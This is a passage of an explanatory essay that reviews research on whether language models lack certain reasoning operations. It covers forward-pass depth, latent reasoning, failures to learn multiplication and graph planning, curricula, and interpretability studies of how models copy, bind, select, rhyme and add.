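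That description fits the scores, but the tests are weak evidence of how much one pass can hold. The digits stay in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to remember them as a person does. It also answers one token at a time, so each pass only has to find the next digit and never has to hold all fifteen at once. Veitsman and colleagues found that other models from 2024 were worse in the reverse direction too, and they traced that weakness to pretraining. The same cause could explain much of the backward score here.

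The models did worst on tests of control. In one test, they had to sort cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning, using only feedback on whether each choice was right. Given the same instructions as people, the six models chose correctly between 12% and 32% of the time, compared with 77% for healthy adults. Explaining a strategy raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 32% to 48%. Another test required the models to respond to the middle letter of a row and ignore the letters around it. Written reasoning helped a great deal on this test, raising one small model's accuracy on the hard cases from 47% to 91%, but it helped little with card sorting and did not consistently improve scores on the memory tests. Some models repeated their reasoning and never reached an answer.

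It is unclear whether current models would still fail these tests. The models in Lee's experiment of November 2026 followed 1,000 room swaps without a mistake when they reasoned in writing, so models may now have much less trouble updating information.

### Running the layers again

If one forward pass is too small, the obvious remedy is to let the network keep computing without converting its results into words. A looped network, such as Zhang and colleagues', runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final state back into the first layer in place of a token, and repeats this for several steps. The state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it can carry far more information than a token.

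Latent reasoning multiplies the available depth. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method, 100 latent steps would raise the bound for a model like the largest Gemma from under 12,000 operations to more than a million, assuming people can't read the intermediate states. In a recurrent network, depth grows with the length of the text. If a model can also store unreadable states in a lasting memory and work on them again later, there is no bound.

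Models may not make good use of the extra steps. In *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined latent reasoning in two small models, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. On puzzles that require following links through a network of concepts, they decoded the candidates that the model favoured after each latent step. Early steps followed the links outward to new candidates. Later steps mostly reordered the existing candidates, and sometimes moved a correct answer out of first place.

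One of their experiments bears on operations that words can't capture. While the model was still exploring, the researchers converted its state into the single most likely token, added that token to the text and let the model continue. Progress toward the answer then slowed markedly. Disturbing the state by a similar amount without turning it into a token did much less harm. Apparently, the state held several possibilities at once, and writing down one interfered with the others. The third view predicts this kind of loss, although the model was small and the puzzles were artificial.

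Latent reasoning models usually run a fixed number of latent steps on every problem. Chen and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate how much further progress was likely from the states so far, and stopped early when the estimate was low. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose in every setting they tried, with the largest gain from 71.7% to 78.9%, and the method used up to 29% fewer latent steps. They compared it with latent reasoning that used a fixed number of steps, so the gains don't show that latent reasoning works better than writing the steps out.

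In the online exchange *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, one participant argues that written reasoning is probably enough if training teaches models to use it well, and that companies will otherwise build large recurrent models. In a follow-up essay, Lunt accepts that recurrence would help but calls it an optimisation of a flawed process. Lunt argues that discovering something new means searching an enormous space of possibilities, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. That training took at least ten billion times as much computation as running the finished program on one game. If new ideas require a search on that scale, a few more loops through the layers would make little difference.

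## The view that training gives no path to some operations

Extra computation helps only if training produces weights that use it. On the fourth view, models lack some operations because gradient descent never reaches the weights that would perform them, although such weights exist.

Gradient descent can refine a crude, early version of a method only if that version already reduces the error a little, and for some tasks it doesn't. Suppose a network receives the results of ten fair coin flips and has to classify the number of heads as odd or even. If it uses only nine of the flips, it does no better than guessing, because the tenth decides the answer. Only the complete method reduces the error, so no series of small improvements leads to it.

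Shortcuts add to the problem. Most tasks have easy parts, and training first finds a method that handles only those, because it reduces the error from the start. Once the network gets the easy parts right, they stop contributing to the gradient. The remaining part may be like the coins, leaving the network at a local optimum, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement even though a very different setting would be far better.

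### Multiplying two four-digit numbers

The clearest example is multiplication without written working, which Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits. Each digit *c*ₖ of the answer then follows from four short formulas:

- column sum: *s*ₖ = the sum of all products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*
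- running sum: *t*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁, where *r*ₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column (0 for the first)
- answer digit: *c*ₖ = *t*ₖ mod 10, the last digit of the running sum
- new carry: *r*ₖ = ⌊*t*ₖ / 10⌋, the running sum without its last digit

To find the thousands digit of 2,749 × 3,586, one has to work through four columns:

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
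|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9×6 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 9×8 + 4×6 | 96 | 5 | 101 | 1 | 10 |
| Hundreds | 9×5 + 4×8 + 7×6 | 119 | 10 | 129 | 9 | 12 |
| Thousands | 9×3 + 4×5 + 7×8 + 2×6 | 115 | 12 | 127 | 7 | 12 |

The digit is 7 (the full answer is 9,857,914), and it depends on ten of the sixteen products.

Bai and colleagues trained two copies of a small transformer, with two layers of four attention heads each, on the same 80,800 problems. The first copy had ordinary training and saw each problem followed by its answer, units digit first. The second copy initially also saw the working, placed between the problem and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none was left. By the end, both copies had to give the answer straight after the problem.

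The copy that had started with written working got every test problem right. The other copy got fewer than 1% right, and training it for more than four times as long made no difference. It also got about 99% of its training problems wrong, so it had not memorised them. A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better after ordinary training. Since the two small networks had the same design, some set of weights must let that design multiply correctly, but ordinary training didn't find them.

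Size may still matter at a larger scale. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 2-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95%, far above 1%.

### Where the training signal runs out

The successful network stores products early and fetches them later. In the first layer, a head attends to two digits, one from each number, and leaves a blend of their codes in the state at the current position. The blend identifies the pair, so later parts of the network can compute the product. Before the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions where the relevant pairs are stored. For the hundreds digit in the example, the pair (7, 6) would be stored at the units digit of the second number, and the pairs (4, 8) and (9, 5) at its hundreds digit. Two pairs needed for the carry would be stored at the answer's units digit.

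The network with ordinary training never formed these connections. Changing an early digit of the problem often had no effect on the middle digits of the network's answer, even though the correct values of those digits depend on it. A linear formula also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful network's internal states than from those of the network with ordinary training.

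The error on each digit shows that the network learned the units, the tens and the leading digit almost at once, then the hundreds, but never the four digits from the thousands to the millions. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) likewise reports that transformers learn answer digits semi-independently, so progress on some digits need not help with the others.

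The units digit needs one product and the tens digit three, and the leading digits of the two numbers largely determine the leading digit of the answer. The thousands digit needs ten products, and leaving out any one of them usually changes it. A network that has found nine of the ten is therefore in nearly the same position as one that has counted nine of the ten coins. This would explain why Bai and colleagues saw the error on the middle digits stop falling even though those digits kept producing gradients, but they don't prove that it is the cause.

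Their remedy fits this explanation. They added a second error term, for which the network had to predict the running sum at each answer digit from the output of two heads in the second layer:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²

The constant λ sets the weight of the new term. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% without seeing any written working. Each product that the network adds now reduces the squared difference, so it can improve before it gets the answer right. If it leaves out 2 × 6 in the example, its running sum is 115, which is close to the correct 127, but its answer digit would be 5, which is as wrong as any other incorrect digit. However, the researchers had to know how to multiply to choose the extra term, so the remedy doesn't carry over to an operation whose intermediate results nobody can specify.

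Adding partial products seems harder than finding them. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a small model correctly wrote all six partial products of 983 × 43 but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. Its training format required it to sum as many as nine numbers in one step, without running totals.

### Changing the layout

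Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that Bai and colleagues misdiagnosed the problem, and that multiplication seems to need distant connections only because researchers write the numbers as a one-dimensional string. Wei instead used a grid with one cell for each pair of digits. Values move diagonally towards the place where they belong and carries move to the next cell, so every step involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, which processes a three-by-three block of cells at a time, learned this step from binary numbers of two to six digits. By repeating the step, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without error at any length tested.

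This refutes the idea that multiplication requires distant connections no matter how it is written down. It doesn't show that a transformer would learn to multiply with the right layout. Wei also trained transformers on the grid, and they learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei's small network also had help that the networks in the other study lacked, because the grid starts with every product filled in and training gave the correct result of each step. That provides much more signal than a final answer, so the experiment is compatible with the view that ordinary training fails for lack of signal.

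Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) challenge this view more directly in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, where they kept ordinary training and changed only the spacing between digits. They trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit multiplications without intermediate steps. The network got 1% right when the digits ran together, but three runs with a space between digits reached 78%, 80% and 89%. This time the network did learn the middle digits, though still last. Activation patching showed that the state at the space before an answer digit held the carry or the running sum. When the researchers copied in that state from a problem with a different carry, the thousands digit changed to match in up to 84% of cases.

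They suggest that a space helps because the network needs its position for nothing else, whereas a digit's position has to represent that digit and predict the next one. The spaces also give the network more positions to compute in, and the researchers haven't yet tested which of these explanations matters. They ran the version without spaces only once. Their training set was also 12 times as large as the one Bai and colleagues used, and they deliberately included many problems with a lot of carrying. Even so, networks can evidently learn to multiply through ordinary training under some conditions, so a finding that an operation isn't learnable may depend on details as small as whether the data has spaces between digits.

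These are all small networks trained on a single task. Larger models can write out intermediate steps, and the experiments don't show whether current models can multiply four-digit numbers in a single pass.

### Planning with the answer in view

Next-token training can also create a shortcut that isn't part of the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

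During training, the model predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes. From the second node onward, it can look up which node follows the last one, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The cheat doesn't work for the first node, because every path starts at the centre. To choose that node correctly, the model has to trace the path back from the goal.

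Once the model has perfected the cheat, predicting the first node is the only part of training that can still teach it to trace a path, and it provides little guidance. Suppose tracing back takes five steps and the network could perform any of ten operations at each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations reliably gives the right first node, and a combination with four correct steps is typically no better than one with none. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the search grows exponentially with the number of steps.

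The results matched this account. The researchers trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and the state-space model Mamba on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models picked a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When given a random first node, they almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. But when the models learned to write the path backward from the goal, even those trained from scratch did well, because each node then has only one possible predecessor. The models could therefore do the lookups themselves.

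Training a model to predict more than one token at a time also helps. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data, while training the model to predict one further token raised accuracy to 100%. The paper explains this result by analysing a simplified two-layer network, in which the extra prediction gives the first layer its own training signal. That signal teaches the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then learn to look up the node that leads there.

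They also tried trees that branch at every node, where the cheat is useless. Next-token training now improved with more data, but multi-token training was still better in most settings, so the cheat can't be the whole explanation. Gains on other tasks varied widely. On a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with training to predict seven tokens, but on an arithmetic game it rose only from 60% to 65%.

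Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, found similar benefits on mazes and Sudoku from a method that makes the model work out several future tokens in its internal states before it writes one. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several multi-token methods made models considerably worse at predicting the next token.

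The star-graph failure concerns models trained on answers without written reasoning. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, already train with multi-token prediction, and a reasoning model can write the path backward before it answers. So although the failure is good evidence about one way of training, it is weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Searching larger graphs

Most graphs are less regular than star graphs, and finding a path through them takes a more general search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next node on a path from a start node to a goal node. In ordinary random training graphs, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and networks trained on these graphs did poorly when they had to look further ahead. When the training examples covered all distances equally and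 made shortcuts useless, a network learned to search almost perfectly.

It did this for every node at once. Each node's state stored the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged overlapping sets, so the distance covered could double from layer to layer. But as the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks for each graph size, each with eight layers, on up to 236 million examples. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger networks didn't need less training to find the solution. Writing out the search step by step reduced the number of layers needed, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew. These networks were tiny compared with language models, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger ones might do better.

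A later study, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025), gives one reason why larger graphs can do harm. It analyses a simplified transformer that has to determine which nodes are connected. With *L* layers, the model can follow paths of up to 3ᴸ links (nine for two layers, 27 for three). If many training examples contain longer paths, the correct method gets those examples wrong. A crude rule, that two nodes are probably connected if each has many links, gets many of them right, so the gradient strengthens the rule and weakens the method.

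An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs seems to have learned such a rule. It was almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, although no path in those chains has more than nine links. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs small enough for the network, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the exact method.

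*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that larger grids were slightly easier to learn than smaller ones because they contain more connected pairs to train on, so size alone isn't the obstacle.

### Why curricula help

A curriculum presents easier problems, or problems with more help, before harder ones. It helps mainly by letting the network learn one step at a time. In the star graph, five steps with ten candidate operations each make 100,000 combinations. If training could reward each step separately, the network would have only 50 candidates to try.

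Removing the written steps gradually had this effect in the multiplication experiment, because the network had to take over only eight tokens of work at each stage. Yao and colleagues similarly found that starting with shorter chains of facts greatly reduced the data needed for four-hop questions. Ye and colleagues' small graphs work slightly differently, by removing the examples that reward the shortcut.

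A model can sometimes generate its own curriculum. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that tracks rearrangements, like the swapped cups, and writes down each new state. They proved that gradient descent teaches it to do this for short lists, but that it can then handle lists only up to a fixed multiple of that length. They then had the model solve somewhat longer problems, trained it on its own solutions, and repeated the process. Each round doubles the length it can handle, so ten rounds multiply it by about 1,000, up to a maximum set by the size of the model. The proof covers a very simple network, but it shows that a learning path can exist for a task that is thought to be impossible for such a network in a single pass.

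Saparov and colleagues named curricula as a possible remedy for the search failures but did not try one. Designing a curriculum also requires knowing which problems are easier or what the intermediate steps are. This is simple for multiplication, which has a textbook method, but much harder for operations that people perform without being able to describe them, since such operations may be largely absent from text.

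### Common tasks and rare ones

Ordinary pretraining data has no designed order, so which operations a model learns depends partly on how often they are useful. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a simple network that learns many tasks at once. If the network has room for *N* features, it does best to keep the *N* with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. To have the same utility, a feature for a task that makes up 1% of the data must reduce the error on its task ten times as much as a feature for a task that makes up 10%.

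One experiment withheld a rare task for long stretches of training and then brought it back. Small networks learned some of it each time but lost it again as updates for common tasks overwrote it, while large networks retained it and built on it. The same pattern appeared when new tasks were added to the pretraining data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In the simple setup, even the small networks had enough capacity for any single task, so they failed to retain the rare one because of competition during training.

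Earlier language models were clearly better at common tasks and at producing likely text. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was a likely one and 13% when it was unlikely, although the procedure is identical. It also reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. The frequency of the task had a separate effect. GPT-4 correctly translated 42% of sentences into the most common version of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare version. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that such tasks are harder for language models, not that models can't do them.

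Training for reasoning weakened these effects but did not remove them. The same group tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. But it did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, and a gap reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. For some rare versions, it needed far more reasoning tokens to reach the same accuracy as on the common ones.

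More recently, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five reasoning and coding models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python. In five obscure languages, with full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11%, even when it could run its program and correct it up to five times. All the problems are solvable in principle in all five languages.

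Rarity only partly explains the poor scores, because the inventors of these languages also made them difficult on purpose. One of them, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The scores also don't follow the amount of available code. Sharma and Chopra counted 125 public projects in Whitespace and 86 in Befunge-98, yet the models solved nothing in Whitespace and did best in Befunge-98. A fairer test of frequency would use a language as rare as these but as convenient as Python. It is unclear whether newer models still do this badly.

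## Whether a right answer means the same operation

GPT-4 deciphered likely sentences almost four times as often as unlikely ones, so some of its correct answers probably came from guessing the sentence without shifting every letter. A correct guess produces the same output as shifting every letter. Whether a model that guesses well has reproduced the operation of deciphering depends on what counts as reproducing an operation, and people who disagree about missing operations often define this differently.

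Output equivalence requires a model to give the answer that a person performing the operation would give. Process equivalence also requires the model to compute that answer by the same kind of operation. Supporters of output equivalence usually rely on outputs, such as a model correctly checking a calculation when asked. Zhang's claim that transformers imitate exact operations by matching stored patterns is about process, so correct answers alone can't refute it.

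The difference fits Marr's levels of analysis, which *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. The top level is what a system computes, the middle level is the steps it takes, and the bottom level is the parts that carry out those steps. Two systems are equivalent in output if they match at the top level, and equivalent in process if their steps match too. Nobody expects a match at the bottom level, since attention heads aren't neurons.

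Output equivalence is enough for someone who only needs the right total, and testing it only requires questions with known answers. But every test is finite, so a stored table of answers could pass it. Knowing the process lets a researcher predict results on untried inputs. The process is much harder to establish, though, and there may be no single human process to compare it with. To add 36 and 59, one person carries a 1, while another adds 60 and subtracts 1.

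### Copying, binding and selecting

Finding information in a model's internal states doesn't show that the model uses it, so the convincing evidence comes from activation patching and similar interventions.

Copying relies on induction heads, like the one that continues "K7 … K" with 7. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads by giving a model the same 50 random tokens twice and measuring how strongly each head attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. Because the tokens were random, the model couldn't rely on remembered phrases. This score only measures where a head attends. Evidence that these heads cause copying comes from experiments like that of Veitsman and colleagues, who ruined copying in one direction by removing the heads for that direction.

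For binding, suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, took the state from which the model was about to answer and replaced it with the corresponding state from a second text. In that text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The new answer reveals what the copied state contained:

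| Content of the copied state | Answer to the original question |
|---|---|
| "Look at the second pair" | jam |
| "Look for Ann" | ale |
| "Look for pie" | pie |

The nine models tested, all from 2024, mixed the three methods. In a model with 2 billion parameters, position decided nearly every answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20 entries. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers because the signal spread over neighbouring entries, and the other two methods mattered more. Predictions from a formula that combined all three methods had a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1 to the model's probabilities. A formula based on position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all entries as equally likely.

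A person would presumably find Ann's name and read what comes after it. The models can do that too, but they combine it with two other operations, and how much each contributes depends on where the answer is in the list.

Language models use attention directly to select the items that meet a condition, such as the fruit in a list. Each attention head compares a query, computed where the model is about to answer, with a key at every earlier position. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the queries of 79 heads from a prompt asking for the fruit in one list into a prompt asking for, say, the vehicle in a different list. The model then named the fruit in the second list in 86% of cases. This still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit, so the queries must carry the condition and not the answer.

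The transferred condition also worked on lists in other languages and formats. When the researchers disabled these heads, which are less than 2% of the total, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell to 22.5%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 99.6%.

The same model can reach the same answer in another way. If the question comes before the list, the model can mark each matching item as it reads, then look for the mark at the end. When the researchers moved the mark to a different item, the model chose that item. The heads that select fruit played almost no part in finding rhyming words, where transferring the condition worked only 4% of the time. Since the researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly, it must have found the rhymes in another way.

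### Applying a rule to new symbols

Yang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 two triplets of unrelated words with the same pattern, such as "moss key moss" and "lamp tide lamp", followed by an incomplete third, such as "fern coin". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "fern". With an ABB pattern, it would be "coin". The model was right 95% of the time with randomly chosen words, so associations between particular words can't explain its success.

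Researchers found three groups of attention heads that work in succession. Heads in early layers compare the words within a triplet and represent each one by its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers act like induction heads, but operate on roles instead of words, and predict that the next item should be an A. Later heads then look up which word is the A in the unfinished triplet.

To test this account, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which a triplet ended in the same word, but the word was an A in one prompt and a B in the other. Copying the states of the early heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. Disabling any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero, whereas disabling other heads in the same layers had little effect until nearly all of them were disabled.

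This is close to what a textbook would call applying a rule to variables, except that the states that represent roles also keep traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces could explain why a model's reasoning, like people's, sometimes depends on what a problem is about.

### Looking ahead to a rhyme

A poet writing a rhyming couplet may choose the final word first and then write the rest of the line to fit it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides this kind of planning in language models into forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and backward planning, in which the same representation shapes the words leading up to it.

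Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes represents possible rhyme words before it writes a line, and that these representations affect what it writes. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity for "rabbit" and "habit" was present at the line break. Suppressing the activity for "rabbit" changed the middle of the line as well as its end. When the researchers introduced activity for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the new line ended in that word in 70% of cases. They found activity for possible rhymes before the line began in only about half of the poems they examined.

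Other models often rhyme without this kind of plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied internal states between poems with different rhymes. In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, replacing the state at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, even though a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from that state. These models kept attending to the last word of the first line until they produced the rhyme.

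*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reached a more generous conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers could change the rhyme in every model, along with the words leading up to it. But they intervened wherever it was most effective for each model, which could be at the last word of the first line. Changing the state at that word can also change the rhyme in a model that only looks back at it when choosing the rhyme. They also removed the last word of a second line and had the model supply it again without seeing the first line. The model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. This is weaker evidence for planning than it seems, because even a word chosen at the last moment has to fit the rest of its line.

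Hanna and Ameisen tried to test separately whether Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters pick a word in advance and whether they choose earlier words to lead up to it. When the researchers altered the internal representation of the rhyme, the larger models often changed their rhyme, but the new line didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old line had. The larger models did choose earlier words to fit a later one over shorter distances. In "Someone who handles financial records is", activity representing "accountant" made the 14-billion-parameter model write "an" instead of "a".

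Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan using separate mechanisms for separate tasks. Looking ahead to the result of a calculation seems even harder for them. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined a model as it worked out in writing whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. They could read the answer from its internal states with over 90% accuracy after the last digit, but did little better than guessing at earlier digits.

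### Adding without carrying

The best-known example of a model calculating differently from people is in Lindsey and colleagues' study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two pathways at once. One estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", and gets about 92. The other uses only the last digits and retrieves the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model answers 95 because that is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the method still works if the estimate is off by up to four.

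When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced its computation again for this longer conversation and found the same two pathways. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in text, but it learns to add through weight changes that reduce its error.

Judged by its process, then, this model doesn't carry the way people learn to in school. Like people who carry, though, it retrieves single-digit sums from memory. The same internal activity for "6 plus 9" also appears outside arithmetic exercises, when the model predicts the end time in a table of astronomical measurements or the year of a journal article from its volume number. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the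 activity for "6 plus 9" with activity for "9 plus 9", the predicted year became 1998.

Different models may not even add in the same way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating these curves, a method they call the "Clock" algorithm.

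### Following changes in groups

In the swapped-cups example, an observer updates the order after every swap, while a team of helpers combines the swaps in pairs. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* examines which method language models learn. The MIT researchers trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on lists of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects to predict the correct order after each rearrangement.

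A model that updated the order one step at a time would solve one more rearrangement with each layer, while one that combined rearrangements in groups would double the length of list it could handle. Simple classifiers that read the order from the internal states showed roughly the doubling pattern, as did activation patching. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step updating. In MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), Belinda Li, one of the researchers, describes the models as organising changes "into hierarchies".

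It would be odd to count step-by-step tracking as a missing operation. The smaller Pythia model that the researchers mainly used has 12 layers, so it couldn't have followed 100 rearrangements one at a time in a single pass, while combining them in groups takes only seven rounds. A person follows the cups one swap at a time because a person can keep only one arrangement in mind. A network that copied this procedure would have the same limitation, but it couldn't take as many steps as it needed, as a person can.

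Some of the models had learned a second version of the method. They first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then found the right order among the rest by grouping. Which version a model learned could depend only on the order of its training examples. Models using either version were almost perfect on lists of the training length. On longer lists, accuracy fell steeply for both, but models with the odd-or-even step generally failed at shorter lengths. These models could still tell odd from even on some of the lists where they got the order wrong.

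### When a different method is a missing operation

A different method matters when it fails on inputs that the operation itself would handle like any others. Addition works the same way for any digits, and so does the ABA rule for any words. If a model's accuracy depends on which digits or words it is given, it is using a substitute that works only in some cases. Inputs that are unfamiliar, longer than usual or chosen to expose a shortcut can reveal this even when ordinary tests don't.

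Some addition problems expose a shortcut that language models use. To write the first digit of a sum before the others, a model has to know whether a carry will arrive from the right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models look only one column ahead. This is usually enough with two numbers, but it fails if the next column adds up to exactly 9, because whether that column produces a carry then depends on the column after it. With random digits, this happens in one column out of ten. With three numbers, a carry can be as large as 2, and about one column in five is uncertain in this way. This is consistent with the paper's finding that the shortcut breaks down with more than two numbers.

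In 77,778 + 22,222, the carry from the units passes through four columns that each add up to 9. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer network that could add five-digit numbers but failed on cases like this. About one in 22,000 random pairs of five-digit numbers has this pattern, so a test of 1,000 random sums would probably contain none. The failure of such a tiny network is not evidence about current models, but it shows how a model can score almost perfectly without having the operation.

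However, the fruit condition in Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment worked on new lists in other languages, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used its memorised sums in contexts that don't look like arithmetic. A condition or sum that a model can apply to material it has never seen is an operation by any useful definition, even if no person computes it that way. Binding is an intermediate case, because the models' positional method works on short lists but becomes unreliable in the middle of long ones. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of filler between the entries, the method hardly worked in the first half of the list, apart from the first entry.

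Failures on longer inputs are harder to interpret, since people also lose track eventually. In November 2026, Lee tested ten models on five lists of 1,000 room swaps each and let them write out their reasoning. Half of the models solved at most one list. A failure is better evidence that a model uses a substitute operation if it depends on the content of the input when length and difficulty stay the same.

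Li and Webb (2026) ran this kind of test in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, training networks of GPT-2's size from scratch on the ABA and ABB rules. In some versions, each token filled only one role throughout training, so a network could succeed by remembering which tokens were As and which were Bs. The networks were almost perfect on new problems that kept these assignments. When the researchers reversed the assignments, networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary still applied the rule correctly.

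In a second test, Li and Webb calculated the average difference between the networks' internal states for the two rules and added it to the state at the end of the example triplet. If a network represents the rule abstractly, its answer should switch to the other rule's answer. With 100 tokens and no fixed roles, networks that had just learned to solve new problems switched in only 5% of cases, so they were mostly relying on something other than an abstract representation of the rule. With at least 500 tokens, they switched almost every time. Adding rules had nearly the same effect as adding tokens. With a small vocabulary, the abstract method eventually appeared if training continued long after the network was getting the answers right.

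Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, and finally removed attention, leaving a plain stack of MLP layers. That network also learned the abstract method, though it needed about twice as much training. Results were similar on a related task with binding. The variety of the training data largely determined whether these small networks acquired the operation or a substitute for it. These results support the learning path, more than the architecture, as the explanation for why an operation might be missing.

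Architecture can still matter for other operations. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) had networks follow rearrangements in records of running code, which print the current state only occasionally. Transformers failed, while certain recurrent networks did very well. The MIT models, by contrast, had received the correct order after every rearrangement, a much richer training signal than ordinary text or code provides.

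## Whether writing out the steps removes the limits

A model that writes down each new arrangement of the cups can follow many more swaps than it could in one forward pass. If writing helped in the same way with every operation, training, rather than the architecture or the size of a forward pass, would have to explain why an operation is missing.

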